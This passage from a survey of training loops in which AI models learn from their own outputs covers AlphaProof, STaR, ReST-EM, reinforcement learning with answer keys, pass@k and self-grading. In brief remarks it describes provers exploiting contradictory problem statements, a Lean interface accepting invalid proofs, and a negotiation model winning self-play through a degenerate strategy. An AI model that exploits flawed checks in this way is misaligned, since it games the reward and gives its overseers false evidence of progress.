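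The Mathlib examples also made up 10% of every training batch during the loop. In this respect AlphaProof resembles the AlphaGo of 2016 more than AlphaGo Zero. But after the initial stages, most of AlphaProof's training data was proofs it had found itself, and no human had to judge whether they were right.

As training went on, AlphaProof proved or disproved a growing share of the 80 million statements and solved more problems from outside its training data. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems with only 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search, so training did more than make the search faster.

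The table shows the percentage of problems solved with different amounts of computing per problem. A TPU is Google's AI chip. MiniF2F contains high-school competition problems, the second set contains 258 past IMO problems, excluding geometry, and the third contains 189 problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition.

| Computing per problem | MiniF2F | Past IMO | Putnam |
|---|---|---|---|
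| 2 TPU minutes | 96.3 | 33.2 | 27.9 |
| 12 TPU hours | 97.7 | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU days, with extra training | 97.5 | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU days, with extra training | 99.6 | 58.3 | 56.1 |

In the last two rows, a language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of the target problem, and AlphaProof ran its training loop on those variants. At the 2024 IMO, this method solved three of the five non-geometry problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, AlphaProof scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof needed two to three days for each problem, much longer than contestants get, and experts had translated the problems into Lean.

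Both problems it failed to solve were in combinatorics, the study of counting and arrangements. It solved 20% of past IMO problems in that subject, compared with 76% in number theory. Translation into Lean was also least accurate in combinatorics, so less accurately translated training problems may partly explain the lower success rate, but Hubert and colleagues did not test this.

The kernel can't verify that a Lean statement means what its author intended. When Hubert and colleagues checked MiniF2F, they found problems whose assumptions contradicted each other. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a prover can solve such a problem without doing the intended mathematics. A prover trained in a loop on many of these problems could learn to look for contradictions.

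The software around the kernel can also have faults. Kripner and Straka (2026) report in *NanoProof* that the Lean interface they used sometimes accepted invalid proofs. A loop could amplify a blind spot like this, so Kripner and Straka checked every proof again as a separate Lean file. AlphaProof's developers did the same and also checked that no proof relied on unauthorised axioms.

NanoProof is a small, fully open version of the same kind of loop. It first trains on human-written proofs, then repeatedly attempts machine-translated theorems and trains on its successes, with some of the human proofs mixed in. With 16 attempts per problem, it solved 50.8% of MiniF2F using less than a ten-thousandth of AlphaProof's computing. That score reflects the whole pipeline, including training on human proofs. Other provers score far higher. Kripner and Straka cite 99.6% for Seed-Prover, which is built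 on a large language model.

AlphaProof's scores were not the highest possible with its classifier either. *Numina Fuse* (2026) cites a leaderboard that lists five provers as having solved all 672 Putnam problems by September 2026. The provers' developers reported these results themselves, and the scores alone don't show how much a training loop contributed.

### When winning against oneself isn't progress

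AlphaGo Zero's classifier determined exactly who won each game, but AlphaGo Zero trained only against itself. Rock-paper-scissors shows how self-play can fail to produce improvement. A player that always plays rock and trains to beat itself will switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each version beats the previous one in every game, but the player ends up no better than when it started.

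A common remedy is to keep past versions as opponents. In fictitious self-play, a player trains against the average of all its earlier behaviour. In rock-paper-scissors, this average approaches an even mix of the three moves, which no opponent can exploit.

AlphaGo Zero made limited use of past versions. The best version so far generated the training games, and a new network replaced it only after winning more than 55% of 400 games against it. The rock-paper-scissors player would always pass this test, so passing it doesn't rule out cycling. But cycling is less likely in Go, because both players see the whole board and every position has a best move that doesn't depend on guessing what the opponent will do. Silver and colleagues saw no oscillation during training. AlphaGo Zero's wins over earlier AlphaGo programs are better evidence of progress than this test, since it hadn't trained against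 them.

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) note that self-play is guaranteed to reach optimal play only in certain two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, and only with enough model capacity and computing. They tested self-play in Deal or No Deal, a negotiation game that Lewis and colleagues introduced in 2017. Two players divide five to seven items (books, hats and balls), which are worth different amounts to each player. They exchange messages, then each submits a private proposal. If the proposals don't match, both get nothing.

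Each player's reward was its own points plus $\lambda$ times the other player's. The game is the original one when $\lambda$ is 0, cooperative when it is 1, and strictly competitive when it is −1. In each round, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 played 500 games, and the model then trained on the dialogues with above-average scores. The table shows the mean scores.

| | Start | Best in ten rounds | Highest possible average |
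|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, against itself | 0.4 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Original game, against people | 0.8 | 4.9 | |
| Cooperative game, with itself | 0.7 | 12.1 | 15 |
| Cooperative game, with people | 4.6 | 11.6 | |

The trained model did better than untrained GPT-4, a stronger model that scored 4.3 and 8.8 when playing itself. But scores levelled off or fell by about the tenth round, and the cooperative score with people began falling earlier. When the model trained on 300 games between people before starting self-play, self-play raised its score against people from 4.8 to 5.7 in two rounds, but the score then fell to 5.5.

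Most of the gain came from reaching agreements more often. In the original game, the share of self-play games that ended in agreement rose from 6.8% to 96.4%. Dividing the scores by these rates gives roughly six points per agreement both before and after training. In the cooperative game, the score per agreement also rose, from about 10 points to 13. When the model played the original game against people, Liao and colleagues found no improvement over the rounds once they excluded games without an agreement. The model had learned to follow the rules and stop inventing items, but there was little sign that it had learned to bargain.

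The score in this game was exact, so classifier errors don't explain the plateau. The filter kept any dialogue that scored above the average, and once nearly every game ended in agreement, failed games no longer lowered that average. The filter could select better bargaining only if it appeared in the model's own games. Liao and colleagues suspect that further improvement would require a different training method.

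The strictly competitive version went worst, although it is the closest of the three to Go. The model learned to submit the items its opponent should receive instead of its own. Two copies that both do this still produce matching proposals, so agreements in self-play became more common. But with other players the habit didn't work. In preliminary tests, about 95% of games with people ended without agreement, and the model didn't improve against GPT-4. Very few of the early games had earned any points, so a few odd successes strongly influenced what the model learned.

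Liao and colleagues also tried two openly available models, Mixtral 8x7B and LLaMA-2-70B, but both scored above zero too rarely to improve even in the first round.

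## Human-written problems with known answers

Lean's kernel can check a proof only if the problem is in a formal language, and most mathematics exists only in prose. But textbooks and competitions contain many problems with known final answers, and a program can easily compare a model's answer with the known one. In a loop built on these problems, people write the problems and answers, and the model writes the reasoning.

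The answer key is a nearly exact classifier of final answers, but it gives a lucky guess the same grade as a sound argument.

### STaR: keeping the reasoning that works

An early version of this loop for language models comes from Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, a large set of questions with answers, and about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round had four steps:

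1. The model reads the examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
2. A program discards the attempts that reached a wrong answer.
3. The model tries the failed questions again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and the program again keeps only attempts that end in that answer.
4. The researchers remove the hints and fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything the program kept. The resulting model writes the next round's attempts.

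The hints are included because a filter can't select answers that the model never gives. Without hints, improvement ends when the model stops solving new questions. A model that is given the answer can work backwards from it. For example, if a question asks where you put grapes just before checking out and the model is told the answer is "grocery cart", it only needs to explain why a cart makes sense.

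Zelikman and colleagues tested the method on addition, with the working written out digit by digit. At first, GPT-J got less than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds, it got 89.5% of sums of up to five digits right, compared with 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without the working. In runs without hints, the model did badly on sums of each length until it was good at sums one digit shorter. Training on easier problems thus enabled the model to solve problems that it couldn't solve in the first round. When the researchers added longer sums in later rounds, the model also solved many sums that were longer than any in its training data.

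The table shows the percentage of new questions that GPT-J answered correctly on two other tasks.

| Training | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None, with examples in the prompt | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Answers only, without reasoning | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

GPT-3, a model 30 times as large, scored 73.0% on the common-sense questions after training on answers alone. People score 89%.

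These questions had five options, so a guess is right a fifth of the time. The classifier can't detect bad reasoning that reaches the right answer, so the loop kept some of it. In a typical failure, the output included a property that the answer must have and, with no explanation, the assertion that the chosen option had it. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling at a higher temperature to collect more correct answers, but this produced more right answers with wrong reasoning. In arithmetic, the written working became nonsense and progress stalled.

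The answer key can also be wrong or arbitrary. One question in the set asks where Billy might have been when he bought coffee and waited for his wife to arrive from France. The options include an airport and a train station, but only the train station is marked correct. Hints probably make such errors worse, because the model then trains on an argument for whatever answer is in the key.

However, the answer key doesn't limit the model to human methods. GPT-J solved one seven-step school problem in a single step by ignoring redundant information. Crowdworkers also preferred its explanations of common-sense answers to human-written ones, though Zelikman and colleagues think this shows how hard it is to get good explanations from people, not that the model reasons at a human level.

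### ReST-EM: larger models and overfitting

Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) ran a similar loop, called ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models in *Beyond Human Data*. They left out the hints, which in early tests had produced many more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. The model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition mathematics problems. The researchers kept at most ten correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems wouldn't dominate, and fine-tuned the original model on them. They did the same with 2,342 programming problems, using program tests as the classifier.

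In mathematics, most of the gain came in the first round. The largest model solved 41% of the test problems after the second round and 41.9% after the third, while its accuracy on the training problems rose steadily. In programming, the second round lowered test accuracy. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which means the model learned things specific to its training problems. The programming set was about a third the size of the mathematics set, which would make overfitting more likely.

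The researchers also tested whether repeating the loop helped. When they took three times as many solutions per problem from the original model and trained once, accuracy was 40.3%, 1.6 points lower than after three rounds. This suggests that later rounds add something that more samples from the same model don't. But the gap is small, and they didn't repeat their training runs. In another test, 4,000 problems gave slightly worse results than 2,000, so some of these differences may be noise.

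Singh and colleagues made a comparison that is more relevant to the supposed human ceiling. They compared training a model on one human-written solution to each of about 5,000 problems with training it on one of its own solutions to each. The model's own solutions worked better, and the researchers suggest this is because they were closer to how the model already writes. People had still supplied every problem and answer, and the researchers note that someone would have to collect a new set for each new task.

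### From filtering to reinforcement learning

STaR and ReST-EM are now mainly of historical interest, because most developers of reasoning models have moved to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The classifier is the same, but STaR and ReST-EM trained only on correct answers, while reinforcement learning also makes wrong answers less likely. Reinforcement learning also updates the model after each small batch of attempts instead of after a pass through the whole set, so the attempts always come from a recent version.

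The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its developers first made a version called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a pre-trained model, without any examples of human reasoning, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). A program set the reward by fixed rules. It compared the model's answer with the known answer or ran the model's code, and it also checked the format.

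*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1, the developers therefore collected thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning before starting reinforcement learning. They later fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 samples, which combined its own best outputs with other material, and ended with a stage that also used reward models trained on preferences. R1-Zero is therefore the better example of a loop that relies on an answer key, because R1's developers needed this additional data and training to make a usable product.

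### How an answer key runs out

Developers can train a model on a fixed set of problems many times because they can use each known answer to grade any number of attempts, whereas a human-written solution gives the model only one text to imitate. A model that has improved since the last pass will also make different attempts at the same problems.

However, a problem only helps while the model sometimes solves it and sometimes doesn't, because the algorithm calculates an attempt's advantage as its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation. The table shows the advantages for groups of eight attempts in GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind.

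| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a correct attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | |

If one attempt succeeds and the other seven fail, training pushes the model strongly toward the successful one. But if all eight attempts get the same reward, each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the problem has no effect on the model. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that this happens with the problems a developer would most like the model to learn from, those it can't yet solve.

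If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that a group of eight attempts contains both right and wrong answers is $1-p^8-(1-p)^8$. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts needed to get at least one of each as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$.

| Chance of solving the problem | Groups of 8 that give a signal | Average attempts needed for a signal |
|---|---|---|
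| 50% | 99.2% | 3 |
| 10% or 90% | 57.0% | 10 |
| 1% or 99% | 7.7% | 100 |
| 0.1% or 99.9% | 0.8% | 1,000 |

A problem that the model solves half the time is useful in almost every pass, but one that it solves 99% of the time is useful in only about one pass in 13. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open training system, reports that the number of fully solved problems keeps growing during training. The system skips problems whose attempts are all right or all wrong and keeps sampling until the batch is full of useful ones. This reached the same performance in fewer training steps, but it requires more attempts per step and can't add problems to the set.

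Overfitting can begin well before the signal disappears. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 mathematics problems for 450 steps of 128 problems each, or about 29 passes through the set. In the first 150 steps, accuracy rose from 9.9% to 26.1% on the training problems and from 10.2% to 25.1% on new problems from the same collection. Over the next 300 steps, it rose to 42.5% on the training problems but only to 28.3% on the new ones.

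The open projects that Yue and colleagues examined mostly reused existing collections. One series of mathematics models used the training problems from two standard test sets, and a programming model used 12,000 problems from the coding practice website LeetCode and a collection called TACO.

### Does training add ability?

Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it more reliable at things it could already do. The main evidence is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. To estimate it, researchers collect $n$ attempts at each problem, with $n$ at least as large as $k$. If $c$ of them are correct, the chance that a random selection of $k$ includes a correct one is

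$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

and pass@k is the average over all problems.

The choice of $k$ can reverse a comparison. Before training, a model might solve 60 of a test's 100 problems half the time and the other 40 only 1% of the time. After training, it might solve the 60 easier problems 90% of the time, 20 of the harder ones half the time, and the remaining 20 never.

| | Before training | After training |
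|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 30.4% | 64.0% |
| pass@64 | 79.0% | 80.0% |
| pass@256 | 96.9% | 80.0% |

The trained model does far better with one attempt per problem, but with 69 or more attempts, the untrained model solves more of the problems.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models (the models before this training) overtook them when $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at $k = 128$. In the run with 2,000 training problems, pass@256 on new problems fell from 69.1% to 63.9% while pass@1 nearly tripled.

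Yue and colleagues also compared which problems the models could solve. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed, but failed to solve four that the starting model had solved. They conclude that the trained models' ability is "bounded by the base model".

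With 1,024 attempts at each problem, a model could get some answers right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a pass@1024 of 64%. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On AIME, they found at least one valid solution to five of the six problems they could judge for the base model, and to four of six for the trained model. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, because a program has to pass every test. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although the manual checks covered few problems.

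Their argument that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the base model is weaker, because they measured the probability of that reasoning under the base model for only two problems. A solution can also be fairly probable under the base model even if the model would never complete it on its own.

Other results suggest that training adds ability. Singh and colleagues' fine-tuned PaLM 2 model outperformed the original at every $k$ they tried. ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, reports gains on tasks where the base model failed at every $k$. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would let a model overtake its base, but in their run, pass@256 got worse the longer they trained.

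"Failure at any $k$" can only refer to the values of $k$ that someone has tested. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate of up to about 1.2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A larger test might find a solution, so results like these can show that the base model rarely succeeds, but not that it never could.

The choice of task matters for a similar reason. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training on answers can build new abilities by making a model better at the smaller steps that make up a hard problem. Suppose a problem takes 20 steps and a base model gets each step right half the time. It will solve the problem about once in a million attempts, so its pass@1024 is about 0.1%. If practice on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem in about 36% of attempts.

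By Yue and colleagues' measure, that is a new ability, but the model could already do each step half the time, so the disagreement is partly about what to call this. This case also suggests that such gains are to be expected on tasks with long chains of steps, where shorter versions are available for practice, as in STaR's addition problems. If a base model already solves most of a test's problems within a few hundred attempts, pass@k can reveal few new abilities.

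### Evidence from 2026

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tried to separate the useful effects of training from the loss of variety. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on 120 AIME problems. They then built a hybrid of the base and trained models. At each token, the hybrid uses the trained model's most likely choice if it differs from the base model's, and otherwise samples from the base model. Only about 4% of the tokens came from the trained model.

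| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Hybrid | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained one at $k = 256$, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But the hybrid kept nearly all of the trained model's advantage on single attempts and outperformed it on many attempts. The hybrid's lead over the base model at $k = 256$ could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Choosing at random between the two models for each whole solution didn't have the same effect. With the share of solutions from each model set to match the hybrid's pass@1, this mixture reached only 61.5% at $k = 256$.

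The trained model did poorly at large $k$, but it had learned to make better choices at a small number of points. It had also lost variety, though the hybrid suggests that a model can make those better choices without losing as much. Zhang, Lu and colleagues say this doesn't prove that training created reasoning the base model couldn't have produced.

They also made the base model favour its own most probable solutions. This gave no consistent gain on AIME, so training did more than strengthen existing preferences. But forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the improvement in pass@1, which doesn't look much like new mathematical ability. Still, copying the trained model's style wasn't enough by itself. When they forced the base model to write "Wait" at fixed kinds of places, to imitate the trained model's self-checking, accuracy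 fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

Cai and colleagues tried to extend what a model can solve. In five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary training on an answer key lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 points. They then added a step before each of three rounds of training. The model attempted every training problem up to 256 times, and the researchers selected ten problems it had solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten it hadn't solved at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to these 20 problems, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them before continuing with reinforcement learning. With this added step, pass@256 ended an average of 9.8 points above that of the base models.

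The teacher's solutions serve the same purpose as STaR's hints, but they bring in another model's knowledge, so the loop no longer relies only on an answer key. Yue and colleagues had also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning outperformed its base model at every $k$. These experiments all used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and larger models may behave differently. For models of this size, ordinary training on a fixed answer key has mostly made existing abilities more reliable, while adding a few outside solutions has extended the range of problems a model can solve.

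## A model that judges its own answers

Without an answer key, a model has to grade its own answers, usually under a different prompt from the one it used to write them. Developers then train it on the results. People supply at most the questions. This can work if the model recognises good answers more reliably than it produces them, but it may well miss its own mistakes when grading.

### The generation-verification gap

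*Mind the Gap* (2024) measures this advantage as the generation-verification gap, which is how much better a model's outputs become when its own scores decide which of them to keep. If $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model answers prompt $x$ with $y$, $q$ is the true quality of an answer, and $w$ is the weight that the model's own score gives it, then

$$\text{gap} = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}[q(x,y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}[q(x,y)], \qquad p_w(y\mid x)\propto p(y\mid x)\,w(x,y)$$

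When answers are either correct or wrong and the model only accepts or rejects them, this becomes

$$\text{gap} = \frac{c(1-c)(a-b)}{ca+(1-c)b}$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates at which the model accepts correct and wrong ones. The gap is positive whenever $a$ is above $b$, which is the condition that Rad and colleagues found for a noisy check.

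The gap shrinks as the model improves, even if its grading stays the same. In the first section's worked example, a filter that accepted 90% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones added 49.2 points in round 1 but only 4.2 in round 3.

*Mind the Gap* reports relative gaps on school mathematics for Qwen-1.5 models. The table shows these gaps as percentages, both when the model grades an answer by directly choosing "correct" or "incorrect" and when it writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

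| Parameters | Direct choice | Verdict after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | −1.62 | −0.07 |
| 1.8 billion | 2.36 | 1.04 |
| 4 billion | 4.55 | 2.26 |
| 7 billion | 7.46 | 3.98 |
| 14 billion | −6.09 | 1.79 |
| 32 billion | −2.30 | 3.07 |
| 72 billion | 4.61 | 3.43 |

A negative gap means selection makes the outputs worse. With the direct choice, the gap grows with model size up to 7 billion parameters and then turns negative for the next two sizes, so a larger model isn't always a better judge of its own answers. When the model reasons before its verdict, the gap is smaller in most cases, but it is negative only for the smallest model. Size isn't the only factor, since the 0.5-billion-parameter model of the next generation, Qwen-2, has a gap of 3.01 with the direct choice.

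### Sharpening

When a model scores its own answers, it isn't obvious what training on those scores could add. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) describes this training as sharpening, or moving probability towards answers the model already rates highly. The rating could be a verdict the model writes or the probability it gives to an answer.

The paper argues that models have "hidden knowledge". A model's ratings of its own answers often correlate with their quality, but finding a highly rated answer can take a lot of computation. Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this, because it works one token at a time. For example, a model might begin 60% of its answers with "Let", split evenly among three solutions, and the other 40% with "Since", all reaching a fourth solution. Choosing the most likely first token then leads to a solution with a probability of 20% and misses the one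 with 40%. Sharpening through training does the search in advance and stores the result in the model's parameters.

Under Ferbach and colleagues' formula for repeated picking, if the reward is the logarithm of the original model's probability $p_0$, the distribution after $t$ rounds is proportional to $p_0^{\,1+t}$. The table applies this to two questions. On the first, the original model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and six wrong answers 10% of the time each. On the second, it gives the correct answer 30% of the time, one popular wrong answer 40% of the time, and three other wrong answers 10% of the time each.

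| Correct answers after | Correct answer is the most common | A wrong answer is the most common |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 30% |
| Round 1 | 72.7% | 32.1% |
| Round 2 | 91.4% | 28.7% |
| Round 3 | 97.7% | 23.8% |
| Round 5 | 99.9% | 15.1% |
| Round 10 | 100% | 4.1% |

In the limit, the model always answers each question with the answer it originally gave most often. If questions didn't affect each other, its final accuracy would be the share of questions on which that answer is correct. This can be far above its initial accuracy, but more rounds can't raise it further. Accuracy on the second question also rises slightly in round 1, because the loop removes the rare mistakes before the most common one takes over.

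### The solver-verifier model

Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe the course of such a loop with two differential equations. They measure ability by uncertainty, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a response, so lower is better. Solver uncertainty, $U_s$, is for a response the model simply writes. Verifier uncertainty, $U_v$, is for the response it picks after writing several, dropping those it grades poorly and keeping the most probable of the rest, adjusted for length. Their difference is $G = U_s - U_v$, and they assume that it drives both kinds of improvement:

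$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx kG - b$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe how fast the solver and the verifier improve, with $\alpha$ larger, and $k$ and $b$ describe how strongly the gap drives them. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives an equation for $G$ alone, whose solution is

$$G(t) \approx \delta\,e^{-k(\alpha-\beta)t} + \frac{b}{k}, \qquad \delta = U_s(0)-U_v(0)-\frac{b}{k}$$

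The gap shrinks exponentially to $b/k$, where it stops driving improvement. The solver's predicted limit is

$$U_s(\infty) = U_s(0) - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\,\delta$$

Suppose the solver starts at 100, the verifier at 80, and $b$ is zero. If training doesn't improve the verifier ($\beta = 0$), the solver improves to 80 and stops. If the verifier improves half as fast as the solver, both improve to 60. So in this model, the solver can pass the verifier's starting level only if the verifier also improves during training.

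Sun and colleagues point out that, under the formula, a larger initial gap leads to a lower final uncertainty. But their derivation holds the verifier's starting level fixed, so if two models judge equally well, the one that starts out worse at solving problems would end up better. That is hard to believe, and the error probably comes from assuming that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for both models.

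In the experiments, two small models, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, made ten passes through mathematics questions, training on their own selected answers. On a set of competition problems, Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30.3% to 45.1% and Llama's from 36.0% to 49.2%. These scores are on the training questions, so they don't show how the models would do on new ones. The exponential curves fit Phi-4-mini's uncertainty well, with $R^2$ above 0.9.

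This evidence is weaker than it seems. Most training curves that level off look roughly exponential, and Sun and colleagues estimated the constants from the curves they were fitting. The training also directly minimises verifier uncertainty, which would also fall if the model became confident in wrong answers. They say that their equations describe the pattern but don't derive it from how networks learn.

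They also replaced some of the model's chosen answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model. This raised final accuracy on the competition problems by 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama. On school mathematics, accuracy rose by 0.1 points for Phi-4-mini and fell by 0.8 for Llama. It made little difference whether they added DeepSeek-V3's answers early, late or gradually.

### Logic puzzles with and without an answer key

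Neither theory can determine how much a model loses by grading itself instead of using correct answers. Qi, Baby and colleagues measured this at Google with Knights and Knaves puzzles in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026). Each puzzle describes a group of people, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth, and the model must work out which from their statements. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

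The researchers gave Google's open Gemma 3 models puzzles involving two or three people, without the solutions. Each model wrote eight solutions per puzzle and graded every solution 16 times. A solution counted as good if at least 60% of its grades were favourable and as bad if at most 40% were. The researchers discarded the rest and used direct preference optimisation (DPO) to train each model to favour the good solutions over the bad ones. DPO's loss has the same form as SPIN's, but the preferred answers here are solutions the model graded as good instead of reference answers.

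They tried three extensions of this procedure:

- Iteration repeats the loop on the same puzzles.
- A curriculum trains on puzzles with two or three people, then on puzzles with four or five.
- Revision has the model explain what is wrong with a solution it rejected and then rewrite it. Training uses pairs in which a rejected solution turned into an accepted one.

For comparison, they also ran rounds with an oracle that checked each solution against the known one. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles that the 4-billion-parameter model solved.

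| Training | Oracle rounds | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 62.0 | 10.3 | 31.0 |
| One self-graded round | 0 | 70.9 | 17.5 | 40.7 |
| One self-graded round with revision | 0 | 75.8 | 17.1 | 42.2 |
| Three self-graded rounds | 0 | 75.2 | 19.7 | 44.1 |
| Curriculum, self-graded throughout | 0 | 76.2 | 20.6 | 44.8 |
| One oracle round | 1 | 78.4 | 21.4 | 46.6 |
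| One self-graded round, then an oracle round | 1 | 82.4 | 30.2 | 53.2 |
| Curriculum, self-graded then oracle | 1 | 80.8 | 29.8 | 53.3 |
| Curriculum, oracle throughout | 2 | 84.2 | 28.2 | 53.3 |

Qi and colleagues compare all the self-graded results with a score of 53.3%, which was reached after two rounds of training on puzzles with up to five people. When the number of rounds and the puzzles are the same, one self-graded round scores 5.9 points lower than one oracle round, and the self-graded curriculum scores 8.5 points lower than the oracle curriculum. They report no run with three oracle rounds to compare with the three self-graded rounds.

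Self-grading was good enough for the first round but not a good substitute for the oracle in the second. A self-graded round followed by an oracle round did as well as two oracle rounds. But after an oracle round had brought the model to 46.6%, a self-graded round on harder puzzles raised it to 48.0% at best, and the score fell with stricter grading thresholds.

The gains from iteration are also less certain than the totals suggest. The researchers tried four thresholds in each later round, and the table gives the best result. In the third round, the best threshold gave 44.1%. The other three gave between 40.4% and 42.6%, below the 43.3% the model had reached after two rounds. A developer without labelled puzzles couldn't have known which threshold to choose.

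### Why the larger model came closer

With revision, the 12-billion-parameter model reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% after one round of training with the oracle. Qi and colleagues describe this as 98.5% of oracle performance, but the untrained model was already at 89%, so a better measure is the share of the oracle's gain that the model achieved.

| Model | Start | Self-graded round | With revision | One oracle round | Share of the oracle's gain from revision |
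|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.8 | 12.5 | 0% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 31.0 | 40.7 | 42.2 | 46.6 | 72% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 47.5 | 51.1 | 52.8 | 53.6 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 17.3 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 30.6 | 16% |

The 12-billion-parameter model had much less to gain, since the oracle added only 6.1 points, and the remaining difference of 0.8 points could easily be noise. A second oracle round added 6.7 points for the smaller model. A similar gain for the larger model would put the oracle well ahead of revision, but the researchers don't report that run.

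Their explanation, which they checked on smaller models, is that the larger model is better at correcting itself. When the 4-billion-parameter model revised 100 solutions once, 27 went from wrong to right and 12 from right to wrong. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the two numbers were close, so revision helped very little. They give no such figures for the 12-billion-parameter model, so the explanation is plausible but untested on the model it is meant to explain. Size also seems to be only part of the explanation, because the Qwen model is larger than the 4-billion-parameter Gemma but started lower and gained only two points.

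The models also differed in how well they could grade. In a test on 50 correct and 50 wrong solutions, the 1-billion-parameter model accepted 32% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones, so its grades were nearly useless. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 52% and 42%, a gap that could also be chance in a sample this small. After a round of training, it accepted 62% and 18%. Learning from its own grades had made it a much better grader, as a positive $\beta$ in Sun and colleagues' equations would require.

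A model can be bad at checking answers even when the check is easy. The 4-billion-parameter model graded only 53% to 60% of solutions to these puzzles correctly, depending on the prompt, compared with 81% to 89% on competition mathematics. In principle, the puzzles should be much easier to check than to solve. With eight people there are 256 possible combinations of liars and truth-tellers, but checking one only requires comparing it with the statements.

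Qi and colleagues see their results as sharpening. Over three rounds, the 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, while pass@32 rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. But pass@32 is a poor measure here, because random guessing would score about 60% on it. On MATH500, a set of competition problems where lucky guesses are much rarer, pass@1 also rose, from 75.8% to 78.3%, while pass@32 stayed at about 94%. The researchers didn't report pass@32 for oracle training, so it may not have stayed flat because the model lacked an answer key. Yue and colleagues had found a similar pattern in models trained with an answer key.

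The gains outside the puzzles were small. After training on 20,000 pairs it had graded itself for general reasoning questions, the 4-billion-parameter model gained 2.9 points on problems involving tables and 1.6 on MATH500, but didn't improve on school mathematics. Doubling the data lowered some scores.

### Self-rewarding models and majority votes

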